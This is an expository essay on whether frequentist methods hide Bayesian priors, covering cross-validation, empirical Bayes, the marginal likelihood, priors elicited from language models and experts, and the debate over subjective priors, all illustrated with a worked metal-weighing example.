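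Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, replied in the comments that Bayesianism was never meant as a toolbox. He called it a "coherent background epistemology", so when a frequentist algorithm works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. Steinhardt had argued that frequentist methods easily recover signals with few non-zero components, while Bayesian methods cannot do so in a reasonable time. Yudkowsky answered that the frequentist algorithm was an efficient way to find a good point on a Bayesian landscape.

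That is a plausible account of compressed sensing, since a Bayesian would use a prior under which few components are non-zero. But that prior is not the Laplace prior that matches the method's penalty. So the claim that every success has a Bayesian explanation differs from premise 2, and it does not show that the person using the method holds a prior.

The claim is also hard to test. Another commenter named an algorithm that learns causal structure from data in a setting where, as far as the commenter knew, nobody could write down the likelihood. Without a likelihood, there is no standard Bayesian analysis. Someone may find one later, but until then Yudkowsky's position amounts to a prediction about this algorithm. Yudkowsky conceded that he understood the complete class theorem least of the theorems he relied on, and that it was probably not central to his view. He still thought the fact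 that every local optimum is Bayesian counted against non-Bayesian rules. Steinhardt answered that many of those local optima will be horrible.

A later LessWrong post, *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, calls the theorem the best argument a Bayesian has, but objects that the proof doesn't rely on the prior summarising anyone's knowledge. It also questions explaining least squares by an approximate prior when frequentist theorems explain its success directly. A Bayesian commenter suggested a very wide proper prior, since anyone who got an absurdly large coefficient would suspect a mistake. For the metal weight, a prior with a standard deviation of one gram changes the estimate from 3 to 2.999997 milligrams. This is a fair defence of the Bayesian reading as an approximation, but it doesn't show that people use least squares because they hold such a prior.

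### Weights and beliefs

The theorem shows that, in the two-state case, a frequentist who uses an admissible rule implicitly chooses weights. Choosing a cut-off means choosing how many extra misses to accept for each false alarm avoided, and that ratio fixes the weights. A critic can fairly ask a tester with 16 observations to justify weights of 150 million to 1, and the tester cannot reply that no weights are involved.

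The weights need not express a belief, because the proof derives them from the slope of a line without reference to what the tester thinks. The 5% cut-off for a single observation matches prior odds of 3.6 to 1 if the tester considers misses and false alarms equally bad, but 7.3 to 1 if the tester considers misses twice as bad, although the rule and its error rates are the same. To infer a belief from a rule, an observer would need to know independently how bad the tester considers each error, and to assume that the tester was trying to minimise expected loss. John Pratt, himself a Bayesian, wrote in *Decisions as statistical evidence and Birnbaum's confidence concept* (1977) that some standard methods relate to Bayesian ones mainly through "mathematical (not conceptual) identities".

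Minimax testing shows that the prior a procedure matches can be very different from the tester's own opinion. A tester who wants to keep the larger of the two error rates as low as possible will always put the cut-off at 1, halfway between the hypotheses. If the two errors are equally serious, this cut-off matches even prior odds for any number of observations, so it passes the test of consistency that the 5% level fails. Yet the tester may be almost sure that the null is true, and may have chosen the cut-off to keep the error rate acceptable even if that opinion is wrong.

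## Choosing the strength of a prior from the data

A frequentist accused of using a hidden prior can reply that a Bayesian holds a prior before seeing the data, whereas a frequentist usually tunes λ to work best on the data at hand. On this account, premise 2 is wrong because λ is a tuned number, not a belief. But many Bayesians also tune their priors, using a quantity closely related to the frequentists' method.

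### Cross-validation

In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst predicts each of the k folds from a fit to the others and averages the errors. The analyst repeats this for every candidate λ, then refits the model to all the data using the λ with the lowest average error.

With four weighings and four folds, each fold is a single reading. The first reading is 1 and the other three add up to 11, so the ridge estimate without the first reading is 11/(3 + λ). For λ = 1, this estimate is 2.75, and its squared error on the first reading is 3.06. Over all four folds, the average squared error is 4.44 for λ = 0 and 4.47 for λ = 1. It is lowest, at 4.31, for λ = 0.41, which gives a final estimate of 2.72 milligrams from all four readings. These averages are so close that the choice of λ is mostly luck. Four readings of one object give little information about how far the weights of such objects tend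 to be from their stamped values.

Cross-validation requires a way to score predictions but no prior. Its main drawback is the number of fits, which is 255 for five folds and 51 candidate values. Ridge has a shortcut called generalised cross-validation, which *Generative Bayesian Hyperparameter Tuning* traces to Golub, Heath and Wahba in 1979. It estimates the prediction error from one fit per λ, using the fitting errors and the effective number of parameters. For the four weighings, it gives exactly the same errors as refitting.

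### Maximising the marginal likelihood

The marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over the prior, depends on the prior's variance t². In empirical Bayes, the analyst chooses the t² that maximises the marginal likelihood, then applies Bayes' rule as if that variance had been fixed before seeing the data. For the metal weight, the average reading has variance 1 + t² under the prior. The density at 3 is highest when 1 + t² = 9, so t² = 8 and λ = 4/8 = 0.5, close to the 0.41 from cross-validation. But the density there is only 1.11 times what it is under the laboratory's original prior variance of 4.

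The method has more to work with when many unknown quantities share a prior. Suppose a laboratory has estimates for ten objects, each with a noise variance of 1, and the squares of the ten estimates add up to 20. If the true values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance t², the marginal likelihood is proportional to

(1 + t²)^(−5) × exp(−10 / (1 + t²)).

This is highest when 1 + t² equals the average square, 20/10 = 2. The estimated prior variance is therefore 1, the same as the noise variance, and the posterior mean for each object is half its estimate. The James–Stein estimator, which needs no prior, multiplies the same estimates by 0.6.

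*Empirical Bayes Estimation for Lasso-Type Regularizers* (Yoshida and Watanabe, 2025) gives the general formula for this case. With m estimates whose squares add up to S, the best λ is m/(S − m), which here is 10/(20 − 10) = 1. If S is m or less, noise alone could account for the estimates. The best λ is then infinite and every estimate becomes exactly zero, which never happens in ridge with a fixed λ.

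Ten estimates still leave a lot of uncertainty about t². A prior variance of 0.5 would shrink each estimate to a third of its value, and a variance of 3 would shrink it to three-quarters, yet the marginal likelihoods at these variances are only 1.3 and 2.6 times lower than the maximum.

### A prior on the hyperparameter

A hierarchical Bayesian deals with this uncertainty by giving t² a prior of its own. Suppose the laboratory considers variances of 0.25, 1 and 4 equally probable. Bayes' rule, with the marginal likelihood as the likelihood, changes these probabilities to 30%, 58% and 12%. The three variances would multiply each estimate by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively, so the hierarchical Bayesian multiplies it by the average of these factors, weighted by the new probabilities, which is 0.45.

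For an object with an estimate of 3, the hierarchical posterior has a mean of 1.34 and a standard deviation of 0.87. Empirical Bayes gives a mean of 1.5 and a smaller standard deviation, 0.71, because it treats t² = 1 as known. The lecture note *Bayesian complexity control* presents maximising the marginal likelihood as a simpler substitute for the full average, which can be hard to compute.

An analyst can also go wrong by averaging over the hyperparameter and then reporting the posterior mode. In *Hyperparameters*, MacKay gives an example with four measurements of 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8, each with a noise variance of 1. Empirical Bayes shrinks them to 2.8, −2.8, 2.5 and −2.5, and the mode is almost the same. MacKay then adds four unmeasured objects. The empirical Bayes answers don't change, but the mode's values for the measured objects shrink to magnitudes between 0.035 and 0.040, with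 error bars of only 0.11. The joint density has a tall, narrow peak where all eight values are near zero, but that peak contains little of the probability. In a later paper, *Comparison of Approximate Methods for Handling Hyperparameters* (1999), MacKay concludes that maximising the marginal likelihood adds negligible predictive error under straightforward conditions.

### The marginal likelihood as cross-validation

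Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, proved that the log marginal likelihood is itself a cross-validation score. Their proof starts from the chain rule of probability:

log p(y₁, …, yₙ) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Each term is a log score, the logarithm of the density that the model assigns to an observation given only the earlier ones. The laboratory's first two readings are 1 and 4, and its usual prior has variance 4. Under that prior, predicting 1 from no data scores −2.02, and predicting 4 from 1 scores −2.84. In the other order, predicting 4 from no data scores −2.96, and predicting 1 from 4 scores −1.90. The scores add up to −4.86 in either order, which is the log marginal likelihood of the two readings.

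Because the total is the same in every order, it equals the average over all orders. The predictions that use no data have an average score of −2.49, which is the score for holding out both readings. Those that use one reading average −2.37, the score for holding out one. With n observations, averaging over orders turns each term of the chain rule into the average score over all held-out sets of a given size. The log marginal likelihood is the sum of these averages over sizes 1 to n.

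Ordinary cross-validation uses only one of those sizes, often a fifth or a tenth of the data, and it may use a different score, which can matter a great deal. For the ten objects, leave-one-out cross-validation with the log score gives t² = 1, the same as the marginal likelihood, because once t² is fixed the other nine estimates don't affect the prediction for the tenth. With squared error, it could not choose t², because the prediction for the tenth is zero whatever t² is.

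The sum over all sizes includes predictions made with little or no data, which depend almost entirely on the prior. If the laboratory widens its prior for the metal weight to a standard deviation of one gram, the average score for predicting a reading from no data falls from −2.49 to −7.83, but the average score for predicting one reading from the other falls only from −2.37 to −2.52. Making the prior ten times wider again would lower the first score by another 2.3 and leave the second unchanged. Fong and Holmes calculate that a tenth of the terms in the marginal likelihood come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the available training data.

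Fong and Holmes used 100 simulated observations from a straight line to show that the prior can change which model the marginal likelihood favours. When the prior variance of the slope was 0.1, the marginal likelihood favoured a straight line over a constant by about 26 to 1. When it was 10,000, the marginal likelihood favoured the constant by about 7 to 1 with the same data. They suggest leaving out the early terms of the marginal likelihood, for example by scoring only predictions that use at least 10% of the data. That score was highest for the straight line under every prior they tried.

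### Cases where the two methods disagree

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that the marginal likelihood measures how probable the data were under the prior, whereas someone choosing a model usually wants to know how well it will predict after fitting.

In one experiment, Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 points from a sum of nine pairs of waves, with smaller amplitudes for the faster waves. A model with all nine pairs fitted the true curve much better than a model with three. But the log marginal likelihood was 53.8 for the small model and 28.9 for the large one, or odds of about 65 billion to 1 in favour of the small model. The large model predicted better once it had about 50 points, but its poor early predictions kept its marginal likelihood lower until there were 297 points. When Lotfi and colleagues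 scored only the predictions made after the first 85 points, the large model scored 28.9 and the small one 11.45.

The problem arose because the prior gave every wave the same variance, although the fast waves were much smaller. With a prior that matched the true amplitudes, the nine-pair model predicted well from both small and large samples. A Bayesian can therefore rightly say that the low marginal likelihood was a sign of a bad prior, but someone who used the marginal likelihood to choose between the two models would still have chosen the worse one.

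Lotfi and colleagues also ranked 25 image-recognition networks. Networks with a higher marginal likelihood tended to have higher test accuracy when the prior on the weights was narrow. The relationship reversed when the prior was wide, although the networks' accuracy had hardly changed. This was partly because of the approximation they had to use, which heavily penalises networks with many parameters. Tuning the prior's width restored the positive relationship overall, but it remained negative among the plain convolutional networks when a single width was used for the whole network.

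Lotfi and colleagues' third case was tuning a Gaussian process, in which a length-scale sets how quickly the function can vary. In 100 simulated data sets with a true length-scale of 4, maximising the marginal likelihood overestimated the length-scale on average, especially with fewer than 20 points. The bias disappeared as the data grew. Even so, they describe the marginal likelihood as the standard way to tune Gaussian processes and say it works much better for this than ordinary cross-validation.

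An older comparison also favours the marginal likelihood. In *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), MacKay fitted a smooth curve to 37 points and found that the most probable penalty strength was 2.5, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 5.0. He also chose the strength by prediction error on two test sets, each with more than twice as many points as the original data. The two resulting strengths were further apart than the ends of that range. Held-out error is noisy when data are scarce, and cross-validation has less data to hold out than MacKay had in his test sets.

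A more recent study supports tuning for prediction. Palmer and Dunson (2025), in *Targeted empirical Bayes for more supervised joint factor analysis*, predicted body mass index from exposure to 19 phthalates, chemicals used in plastics, for 1,724 American adults. Their model describes the exposures and body mass index together, and one setting is the share of variation in body mass index that the model's common factors leave unexplained. A fully Bayesian analysis estimated this share at 0.86 to 0.90 for training sets of 100 to 800 people. With 200 people or more, predictions were better when it was about 0.5. The likelihood covers 19 exposures and only one outcome, so it can favour a setting that suits the exposures but predicts the outcome badly. Palmer and Dunson propose choosing this one setting by cross-validation and giving the rest of the model ordinary priors.

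### Using the data twice

Empirical Bayes uses the ten estimates twice, first to set the prior and then to update it. MacKay raised this objection to his own method in *Bayesian Interpolation*, admitting that it had at first left him "discontent". He answered that the real prior is the whole collection of candidate priors, and that using only the most probable one approximates averaging over them all. The approximation is good when the data determine the hyperparameter well. According to MacKay, the relative uncertainty in λ is roughly √(2/γ), where γ is the number of parameters that the data determine well. This is about 14% for 100 such parameters and 1.4% for 10,000. For ten rough estimates it is much larger, which is why the standard deviation of 0.71 was too small.

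Using the data twice does far more damage when there are many hyperparameters. Suppose the laboratory gives each of the ten objects its own prior mean and variance, and tunes them all. The marginal likelihood is highest when each prior mean equals that object's estimate and each variance is zero. This maximum is about 4,700 times the marginal likelihood under the shared prior, and the laboratory reports the raw estimates with complete certainty. Lotfi and colleagues produced a milder version of this problem by tuning a neural network as the prior mean of a Gaussian process. The resulting model was overconfident and predicted poorly away from the training data.

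Cross-validation never scores a fit on the points that produced it, but the objection still partly applies. The analyst picks the prior strength with the lowest of many noisy error estimates, and that lowest estimate is usually too low. A fair estimate of the final method's error requires data that were not used to make the choice.

### What tuning leaves to the analyst

Tuning λ leaves the centre of the prior unchanged. If the ten estimates happen to average 1, a prior centred on zero still halves each of them. If the laboratory also tunes the centre, the best value is 1, and the squared distances from it add up to only 10. Noise alone accounts for that, so the estimated prior variance is zero and all ten objects get an estimate of exactly 1. The marginal likelihood is about 32 times higher under this second prior, but the laboratory had to think of trying it and to decide that the ten objects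 belonged together.

Data can help to choose the family of the prior in the same way. MacKay compared polynomials, splines, neural networks and other models on a second set of points. Hermite functions had a marginal likelihood more than a million times that of any other family, and he had used a Hermite function to generate the data. He recommended inventing as many priors as one likes and using the data to rank them. This works only for priors that somebody has proposed, and in real problems the true family may not be among them.

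Giving the hyperparameters priors of their own still leaves a choice, because those priors have settings too, but the later choices often matter less. MacKay considered an analyst who knows a standard deviation only to within about three orders of magnitude, and who is unsure whether three is the right number. He estimated that this vagueness changes the log marginal likelihood by about ±1, which is a factor of about 2.7 in the marginal likelihood. The differences in log marginal likelihood between his models were often much larger.

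### A prior from a language model

Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, took the centre and shape of a prior from language models and chose its strength by cross-validation. Their reason was that language models usually give the right direction for an effect but an unreliable degree of certainty.

They described five prediction problems to six language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each with and without a reasoning step, and asked for a full set of regression coefficients 50 times. They used the average answer as the centre of a ridge-type penalty. One version pulled every coefficient towards its centre equally. A second pulled harder where the 50 answers agreed, and a third also used the correlations between them. They used five-fold cross-validation to choose λ from 51 values between 0.0001 and a million,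 and to choose the language model for each version. They compared these versions with ordinary ridge, or its equivalent for yes-or-no outcomes, which shrinks coefficients towards zero, and they tuned its λ too.

Each test set came from a different population from the training data. The table shows the range of average improvements over the three versions.

| Problem | Trained on | Tested on | Training rows | Reduction in error |
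|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Newer housing | Older housing | 284 | −0.2% to 7.9% |
| Cancer mortality | Southern US counties | Other US counties | 1,106 | 0.9% to 2.4% |
| Heart disease | Cleveland | Hungary and Switzerland | 242 | 10.8% to 12.4% |
| Diabetes | Age 29 and under | Over 29 | 316 | 3.3% to 3.5% |
| Income | Private sector | Other sectors | 27,124 | −0.05% to 0.00% |

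Error here means squared error for the first two problems and the log score for the others. The 95% confidence intervals for the diabetes results in the table all included zero. To test whether the content of the priors mattered, Langseth and colleagues randomly shuffled the coefficients between variables or flipped their signs, then retuned λ. The real prior beat these corrupted versions in 20 of 24 comparisons at the 5% level. But the prompts contained hints about the expected signs, so some of the useful content came from the researchers. The models may also have been trained on these well-known data sets.

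Cross-validation was better at limiting the damage from bad priors than at finding good ones. For Boston, the 48 combinations of language model and prior type ranged from 2.3% worse than ridge to 11.2% better, and the one with the best cross-validation score was 2.7% better. On three of the five problems, the best score was only 0.06 standard errors better than the second best.

Cross-validation scaled the whole prior up or down, so it could not correct how tight the prior was on a single coefficient. For four of the eleven Boston coefficients, one model gave exactly the same answer 50 times, so the spread was zero. The resulting penalty was so heavy that even the smallest λ on the list would have held those coefficients close to the model's answer.

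On the income data, cross-validation reduced λ almost to zero. Langseth and colleagues point out two possible explanations. The prior may have contained nothing useful, or it may have contained knowledge about the other sectors that could not improve predictions within the private sector, where all the cross-validation took place. Someone who believed the prior would have a reason to keep it in the second case, but the tuning procedure cannot distinguish that case from the first.

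### Whether a tuned prior is still a prior

On a strictly subjective view, a prior tuned to the data is not really a prior, because a prior expresses what someone believed before using the data, and nobody believed beforehand that the ten objects had a variance of exactly 1. A subjective Bayesian can accept the tuned value as a shortcut for a calculation that starts from real beliefs about t², but must then account for the overconfidence it brings. The same applies to the language model's coefficients. An analyst who is unsure how far to trust them should have a prior on their reliability, and cross-validation at best approximates the result of updating that prior.

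A hierarchical Bayesian would say that the prior has two levels, both chosen before the data arrived. The normal distribution with variance 1 is one component of that prior, which the data happened to favour. Under the full prior the ten true values are not independent, because finding that nine are large makes a large tenth value more probable. Gelman, who works this way, responds to a doubtful prior by modelling more of it. In an exchange with MacKay, *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), he wrote that he almost always wishes he were fitting a bigger model, and that "Bigger models need bigger prior distributions".

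An empirical Bayesian can treat the prior as a fact about the world. If the ten objects came off one production line, their true errors have a real distribution, and 1 is an estimate of its variance. Neyman accepted priors of this kind when the distribution was known, and estimating an unknown variance from data is ordinary frequentist work. This reading is much less natural for the Boston regression. Its coefficients are for variables such as the tax rate and the average number of rooms, and it is hard to say what population those coefficients came from.

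The frequentist is therefore right that λ need not be anyone's belief when it is chosen from the data. But this does not distinguish the frequentist from the empirical Bayesian, whose t² is not a belief either. Nor does the reply apply to the decision to shrink the ten estimates towards zero, which the laboratory made before any tuning. Unlike empirical Bayes, cross-validation can select a negative penalty if the candidates include one, and no proper normal prior corresponds to that choice.

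## The objection that priors are subjective

Even if frequentists use hidden priors for some of their settings, their objection to priors might still stand. The objection usually has three premises and a conclusion.

A. A prior expresses somebody's opinion about the parameter.

B. Data cannot show that the opinion is wrong.

C. Public science should rest only on what data can check.

D. So public science should not use priors.

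### Fisher, Neyman and Mayo

The British statistician Ronald Fisher argued for premise A when Bayesian inference was still called inverse probability. *Inverse Probability* (Fisher, 1930) traced the problem to Laplace, who had defined probability by counting "equally possible" cases. Fisher thought this meant calling cases equally probable whenever we have no reason to think otherwise, which "reduces all probability to a subjective judgment". *Uncertain Inference* (Fisher, 1936) added that attempts to define probability in psychological terms had brought "infinite confusion" into a well-defined concept.

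Fisher accepted some priors. If the population under study had itself been drawn at random from a larger collection with known frequencies, he considered Bayes' rule "a perfectly direct argument". He objected to inventing a prior when those frequencies were unknown. He thought a constant prior, which treats all values as equally probable, was as arbitrary as any other invented prior.

Fisher also answered an early version of the charge that frequentists use priors without naming them. Maximum likelihood, his own method, picks the parameter value that makes the data most probable, which is also the posterior mode under a constant prior. He replied that this match comes from two arbitrary choices that cancel out. The constant prior and the mode each depend on the scale used for the parameter, but their combination does not. He argued that anyone who took the posterior seriously would have reported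 its mean or median instead.

Neyman's main complaint, that a prior for an unknown constant has no meaning, applies no matter whose opinion the prior expresses. Berger (2003), in *Could Fisher, Jeffreys and Neyman Have Agreed on Testing?*, notes that Fisher's and Neyman's criticisms mixed several complaints, including subjectivity, the faults of the older inverse probability, and a preference for defining probability as frequency. Showing that frequentist methods are also subjective answers only the complaint about subjectivity.

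In a comment on Gelman's CHANCE column *Ethics and the Statistical Use of Prior Information*, Deborah Mayo objects that "prior information" can refer to beliefs and hunches for which nobody gives any evidence. She finds it ironic that Gelman himself doesn't want other people's posteriors, because he would have to "divide away their prior distributions" before starting his own analysis. *Deconstructing Andrew Gelman* (2014), a post on her blog, examines the remark at length. Gelman's remark is a good reason to publish the likelihood alongside the posterior, but it doesn't show that the posterior is useless, because a reader who knows the prior can remove it. If a laboratory reports an estimate of 2.4 milligrams and says that its prior counted as one reading of zero added to four real ones, anyone can work out that the real readings averaged 3 milligrams.

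### What Matloff would allow

Matloff defended all three premises in his debate with the biostatistician Frank Harrell on X in March 2025. He accepted priors that express what the analyst knows. If earlier data justified the prior, he counted the analysis as frequentist, and he accepted empirical Bayes for the same reason. He objected to replacing "know" with "feel". People often act on private priors, and Matloff thought that was fine for investing their own money. But he thought feelings had no place in medical research, which is a public good, because one doctor's feelings differ from another's.

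The priors still in dispute are either judgements, such as the laboratory's view that manufacturers rarely miss the stamped weight by much, or conventions, such as a flat prior that software applies by default. A convention need not be anyone's opinion, so premise A doesn't cover it, but Fisher's complaint about arbitrariness does.

Some Bayesians accept premise A and reject premise C. *Subjective Priors* (2016), a critical blog post, quotes the psychologists Rouder, Morey and Wagenmakers as calling subjectivity "the key to principled measures of evidence". Harrell instead called the objectivity of frequentist methods an old illusion, and said that anyone who thinks Bayesian methods are more subjective has not looked deeply at frequentist ones.

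Another participant pointed out that a Bayesian can try several priors and see whether the answer changes. Matloff replied that if the priors all give much the same result, the analyst is "basically back to the frequentist realm", and if they give different results, nobody can say which one is correct.

The first half of the dilemma is partly right. When the prior makes no difference, the Bayesian and frequentist numbers are often nearly the same, though the Bayesian still interprets them as probabilities for the parameter. The second half applies to frequentists as well. For a single measurement of 9, the lasso gave an estimate of 8 and ridge gave 6, with penalties whose matching priors had the same variance. We cannot tell from the measurement alone which estimate is closer to the truth. If reasonable priors give different answers, the reader at least learns that the data have not settled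 the question, which is more useful than a single answer from an analyst who tried only one method.

### "You do it too"

Bayesians have made the same reply about many frequentist choices. Gelman and Hennig, in *Beyond Subjective and Objective*, list the share of extreme observations to discard, the bandwidth of a smoother and the 5% significance level. They add that researchers sometimes hide such decisions to avoid charges of subjectivity. Neyman faced a version of this reply too, and his *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* (1977) quotes a critic who considered the minimax rule and fixed levels of 1% or 5% "quite untenable" as guides to choosing a procedure.

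Two frequentists can also draw different conclusions from the same data because they planned to stop collecting it at different points. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times and tails three times, and they test whether it is fair or favours heads. If the plan was to flip it twelve times, a fair coin would give nine or more heads with probability 7.3%. If the plan was to continue until the third tail, a fair coin would take twelve or more flips with probability 3.3%. At the 5% level, only the second result is significant. The likelihoods under the two plans are proportional, so a Bayesian who uses the same prior for both gets the same posterior.

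A frequentist can answer that the stopping plan is a fact about the experiment, and that a researcher can write it down in advance. This is a good answer when a plan exists, but it doesn't help if the researcher stopped collecting data when there seemed to be enough.

The choice of model is a harder case for Matloff, who said analysts can check assumptions such as normality. Harrell disagreed, because establishing normality takes a surprisingly large sample. He added that testing for normality first, and then choosing a method based on the result, changes the method's error rates. With four readings, the laboratory cannot check whether its balance has normal errors. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, asked about assumptions that no data could test. Matloff asked for an example, but Pearl gave none in the thread.

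Reviewers often treat priors more strictly than models. One psychologist reported losing a grant partly because he could not guarantee that the priors he planned to develop would be free of bias. He doubted that the reviewers would have demanded the same guarantee for a psychological model.

The reply defeats the narrower claim that frequentist methods are preferable because they avoid judgement altogether. To keep their preference, frequentists have to show that their judgements are easier to check, or that less depends on them. But the reply doesn't show that priors are acceptable. If premise C is right, a frequentist who relies on an uncheckable assumption also breaks the rule, and the remedy might be to stop relying on it.

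The reply sometimes also exposes an assumption that the frequentist can test. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* (Stephens, 2023) describes the common practice of ranking hypotheses by their p-values. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no effect. Suppose a genetic study estimates the effect of one variant as 0.3 with standard error 0.1, and of another as 1.5 with standard error 0.5. Both estimates are three standard errors from zero, so their p-values are the same. But if both effects come from a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, the Bayes factors in favour of an effect are 18 for the first variant and 2.8 for the second.

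The two rankings are guaranteed to agree only if variants with larger standard errors tend to have proportionally larger effects. Stephens, following the statistician Jon Wakefield, considers this plausible when the standard error is large because the variant is rare, since natural selection may keep variants with large effects rare. But it is implausible when the standard error is large because the laboratory had to infer the variant from neighbouring ones. Even a frequentist who has never thought of p-values as involving a prior can learn from this when not to rank variants by them.

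### Settings judged by performance

The risk formula for an estimator that takes four-fifths of the average is correct however the analyst chose the four-fifths, so even a sceptic who thinks the choice was foolish can use it. This is a better defence of frequentist settings than claiming that they involve no judgement.

By contrast, a sceptic who rejects the laboratory's prior has no reason to accept the 95% probability attached to its credible interval. The objection therefore applies less to a judgement used to choose a method than to one that forms part of the reported conclusion. It also applies less to guarantees about coverage and regret.

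The defence has two limits. First, the laboratory still needs a view about θ, or about how serious different errors would be, to choose between four-fifths of the average and the plain average.

The defence is also limited because Bayesians can use it too. An analyst who used a prior to arrive at four-fifths can report the same risk formula, and the estimate is no worse as a result. The objection therefore applies to the posterior probabilities, but not to using a prior to design an estimator.

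### Checking a prior against the data it predicts

Gelman and the statistician Cosma Shalizi reject premise B. They treat the prior as part of the model, which they test by comparing data simulated from it with the real data. *Non-Bayesianism for Bayesians*, a LessWrong post about their views, notes that this test resembles computing a p-value, although Gelman prefers graphs to a single number.

The prior for the metal weight is easy to test this way. Together with the noise, it implies that the average of four readings has mean 0 and a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24 milligrams. An average at least 3 milligrams from zero would occur 18% of the time, so an average of 3 does not conflict with the prior. An average of 12 would be more than five standard deviations from zero, and the probability of one at least that far out is less than one in ten million. The laboratory would then have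 to conclude that its prior was wrong, that the balance was faulty, or that it had been very unlucky. A prior can also fail because it is too wide. Under a prior with a standard deviation of one gram, an average within 3 milligrams of zero has a probability of only about 1 in 400.

But this test is weak when there is only one object, because the laboratory is checking a whole distribution against a single draw from it, measured with noise. A prior centred on 5 milligrams would pass just as easily as the prior centred on zero, and it gives an estimate of 3.4 instead of 2.4. If a thousand objects shared the same prior, the laboratory could quickly tell from the data which centre was wrong. Premise B is therefore false in general, but close to true for a quantity that is the only one of its kind.

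Analysts can also test a prior before they have any data. *The Prior* (2017) describes a project from about 25 years earlier to build a predictive index from expert judgement. The team expected no data soon, so it tested the prior intensively before accepting it. Such a test can show that a prior has consequences that the people who built it find absurd, but it can't show that the prior is true.

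A strictly subjective Bayesian can't make full use of this reply. If a prior only reports what somebody believed, a surprising result shows that the belief was mistaken, but not that the report was inaccurate. Gelman and Yao (2020) call subjective priors incoherent in *Holes in Bayesian statistics*. Gelman gives an example of a prior that isn't a belief. When a person is weighed on a scale accurate to about 0.1 kilograms, a normal prior for their weight with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10,000 kilograms works well, although it gives a probability of one half to a negative weight. Premise A is false of that prior, and its user can defend the choice by showing that the prior makes no difference to the answer.

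### Whether more data remove the disagreement

Bayesians often reply that the prior matters less as data accumulate. Suppose one analyst's prior for the metal weight is centred on 0 and another's on 5, both with a standard deviation of 2. If the readings keep averaging 3, both analysts' estimates will approach 3.

| Readings | First estimate (mg) | Second estimate (mg) | Posterior standard deviation (mg) |
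|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.40 | 3.40 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 2.970 | 3.020 | 0.199 |
| 10,000 | 2.9997 | 3.0002 | 0.020 |

The gap between the estimates shrinks faster than the uncertainty. The gap is slightly more than one posterior standard deviation with four readings and a quarter of one with 100.

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that, as the data grow, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, with the same variance as that estimate. Credible intervals then nearly coincide with confidence intervals. The theorem requires a correct, smooth model with a fixed number of parameters, and a prior density that is continuous and positive around the true value. If the true value of θ is 3, a prior that gives no probability to values above 2 fails this last condition, and no amount of data will move the posterior to 3.

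The theorem doesn't cover small samples, where priors matter most, or cases where the number of unknowns grows with the data. If the laboratory weighs each new object with a noise variance of 1, an estimate of 3 shrinks to 2.4 under a prior variance of 4 and to 1.5 under a prior variance of 1. Weighing another thousand objects doesn't bring the two estimates closer unless the laboratory uses those objects to estimate the prior variance.

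The statistician David Freedman showed that matters can be worse when the number of unknowns is infinite. In his 1963 example, observations could be any positive whole number, and the probability of each number was unknown. The true distribution was geometric, the distribution of waiting times for a first success, with parameter ¼. He constructed a prior that gave positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, yet the posterior converged on a geometric distribution with parameter ¾. Two years later he proved that, in a technical sense, such failures are typical of priors on these distributions. In 1999 he showed that even for simple normal models with infinitely many parameters, credible regions need not have the coverage one would expect from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem.

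A Bayesian can correctly answer that Freedman's 1963 prior is contrived and that many priors for large models produce posteriors that converge on the truth. But finding out which priors do so requires mathematical analysis of how the posterior behaves at a fixed true value. In large models, then, Bayesians who want to know that enough data will override their prior opinions have to judge their priors by the frequentist standard of performance.

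### Six experts and 1,710 tests

As data accumulate, a prior loses its influence on estimates but not on Bayes factors, which depended heavily on the prior's width in Lindley's paradox. Bayes factors are therefore a hard test of how much prior opinions matter.

For *Expert agreement in prior elicitation and its effects on Bayesian inference*, Stefan, Katsimpokis and colleagues (2022) interviewed six researchers at the University of Amsterdam, two each from social psychology, cognitive neuroscience and developmental psychology. Each researcher stacked virtual chips on a grid of possible effect sizes to show the small-to-medium effects they would expect in their own field, and could then adjust the curve that the software fitted to the chips. For differences between two means, the values the experts thought most likely ranged from 0.1 to 0.6 standard deviations. One expert expected much smaller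 effects than the others.

Stefan and colleagues then used the six priors and a standard default prior to re-analyse 855 t-tests (tests of a difference in means) and 855 correlations from published psychology papers. They called evidence strong if the Bayes factor was above 10 in favour of either hypothesis. The table shows the rate of agreement for the pair of experts who agreed least.

| | Correlations | t-tests |
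|---|---|---|
| Which hypothesis the data favour, all six experts | 77.5% | 89.1% |
| The same, leaving out Expert 1 | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Whether the evidence is strong, all six experts | 46.5% | 69.2% |
| The same, leaving out Expert 1 | 75.7% | 84.8% |

No test gave strong evidence for an effect under one prior and strong evidence against it under another. Large differences in the Bayes factor usually arose when the evidence was overwhelming anyway. For a correlation of 0.3 in a sample of 260, one expert's prior gave odds of about 110,000 to 1 in favour of an effect and another's gave about 60,000 to 1.

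Stefan and colleagues conclude that worries about experts' idiosyncrasies are easily overstated. That seems fair for most pairs of experts. But a reader who happened to consult Expert 1 instead of Expert 6 would have favoured a different hypothesis in more than a fifth of the correlations. The study doesn't show that Expert 1 was wrong, so excluding that expert because the other five disagreed would also be a judgement.

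The study probably understates disagreement, because the interviewers asked the experts to suppose that an effect existed and was positive, so their priors differ only about its size. Researchers also disagree about whether there is an effect at all, and a Bayes factor doesn't include that disagreement. After a Bayes factor of 3 in favour of an effect, someone who started at a probability of 50% would be at 75%, but someone who started at 10% would be at only 25%. But the interviews were about effects in general, and Stefan and colleagues note that experts might agree more about a specific, well-studied effect.

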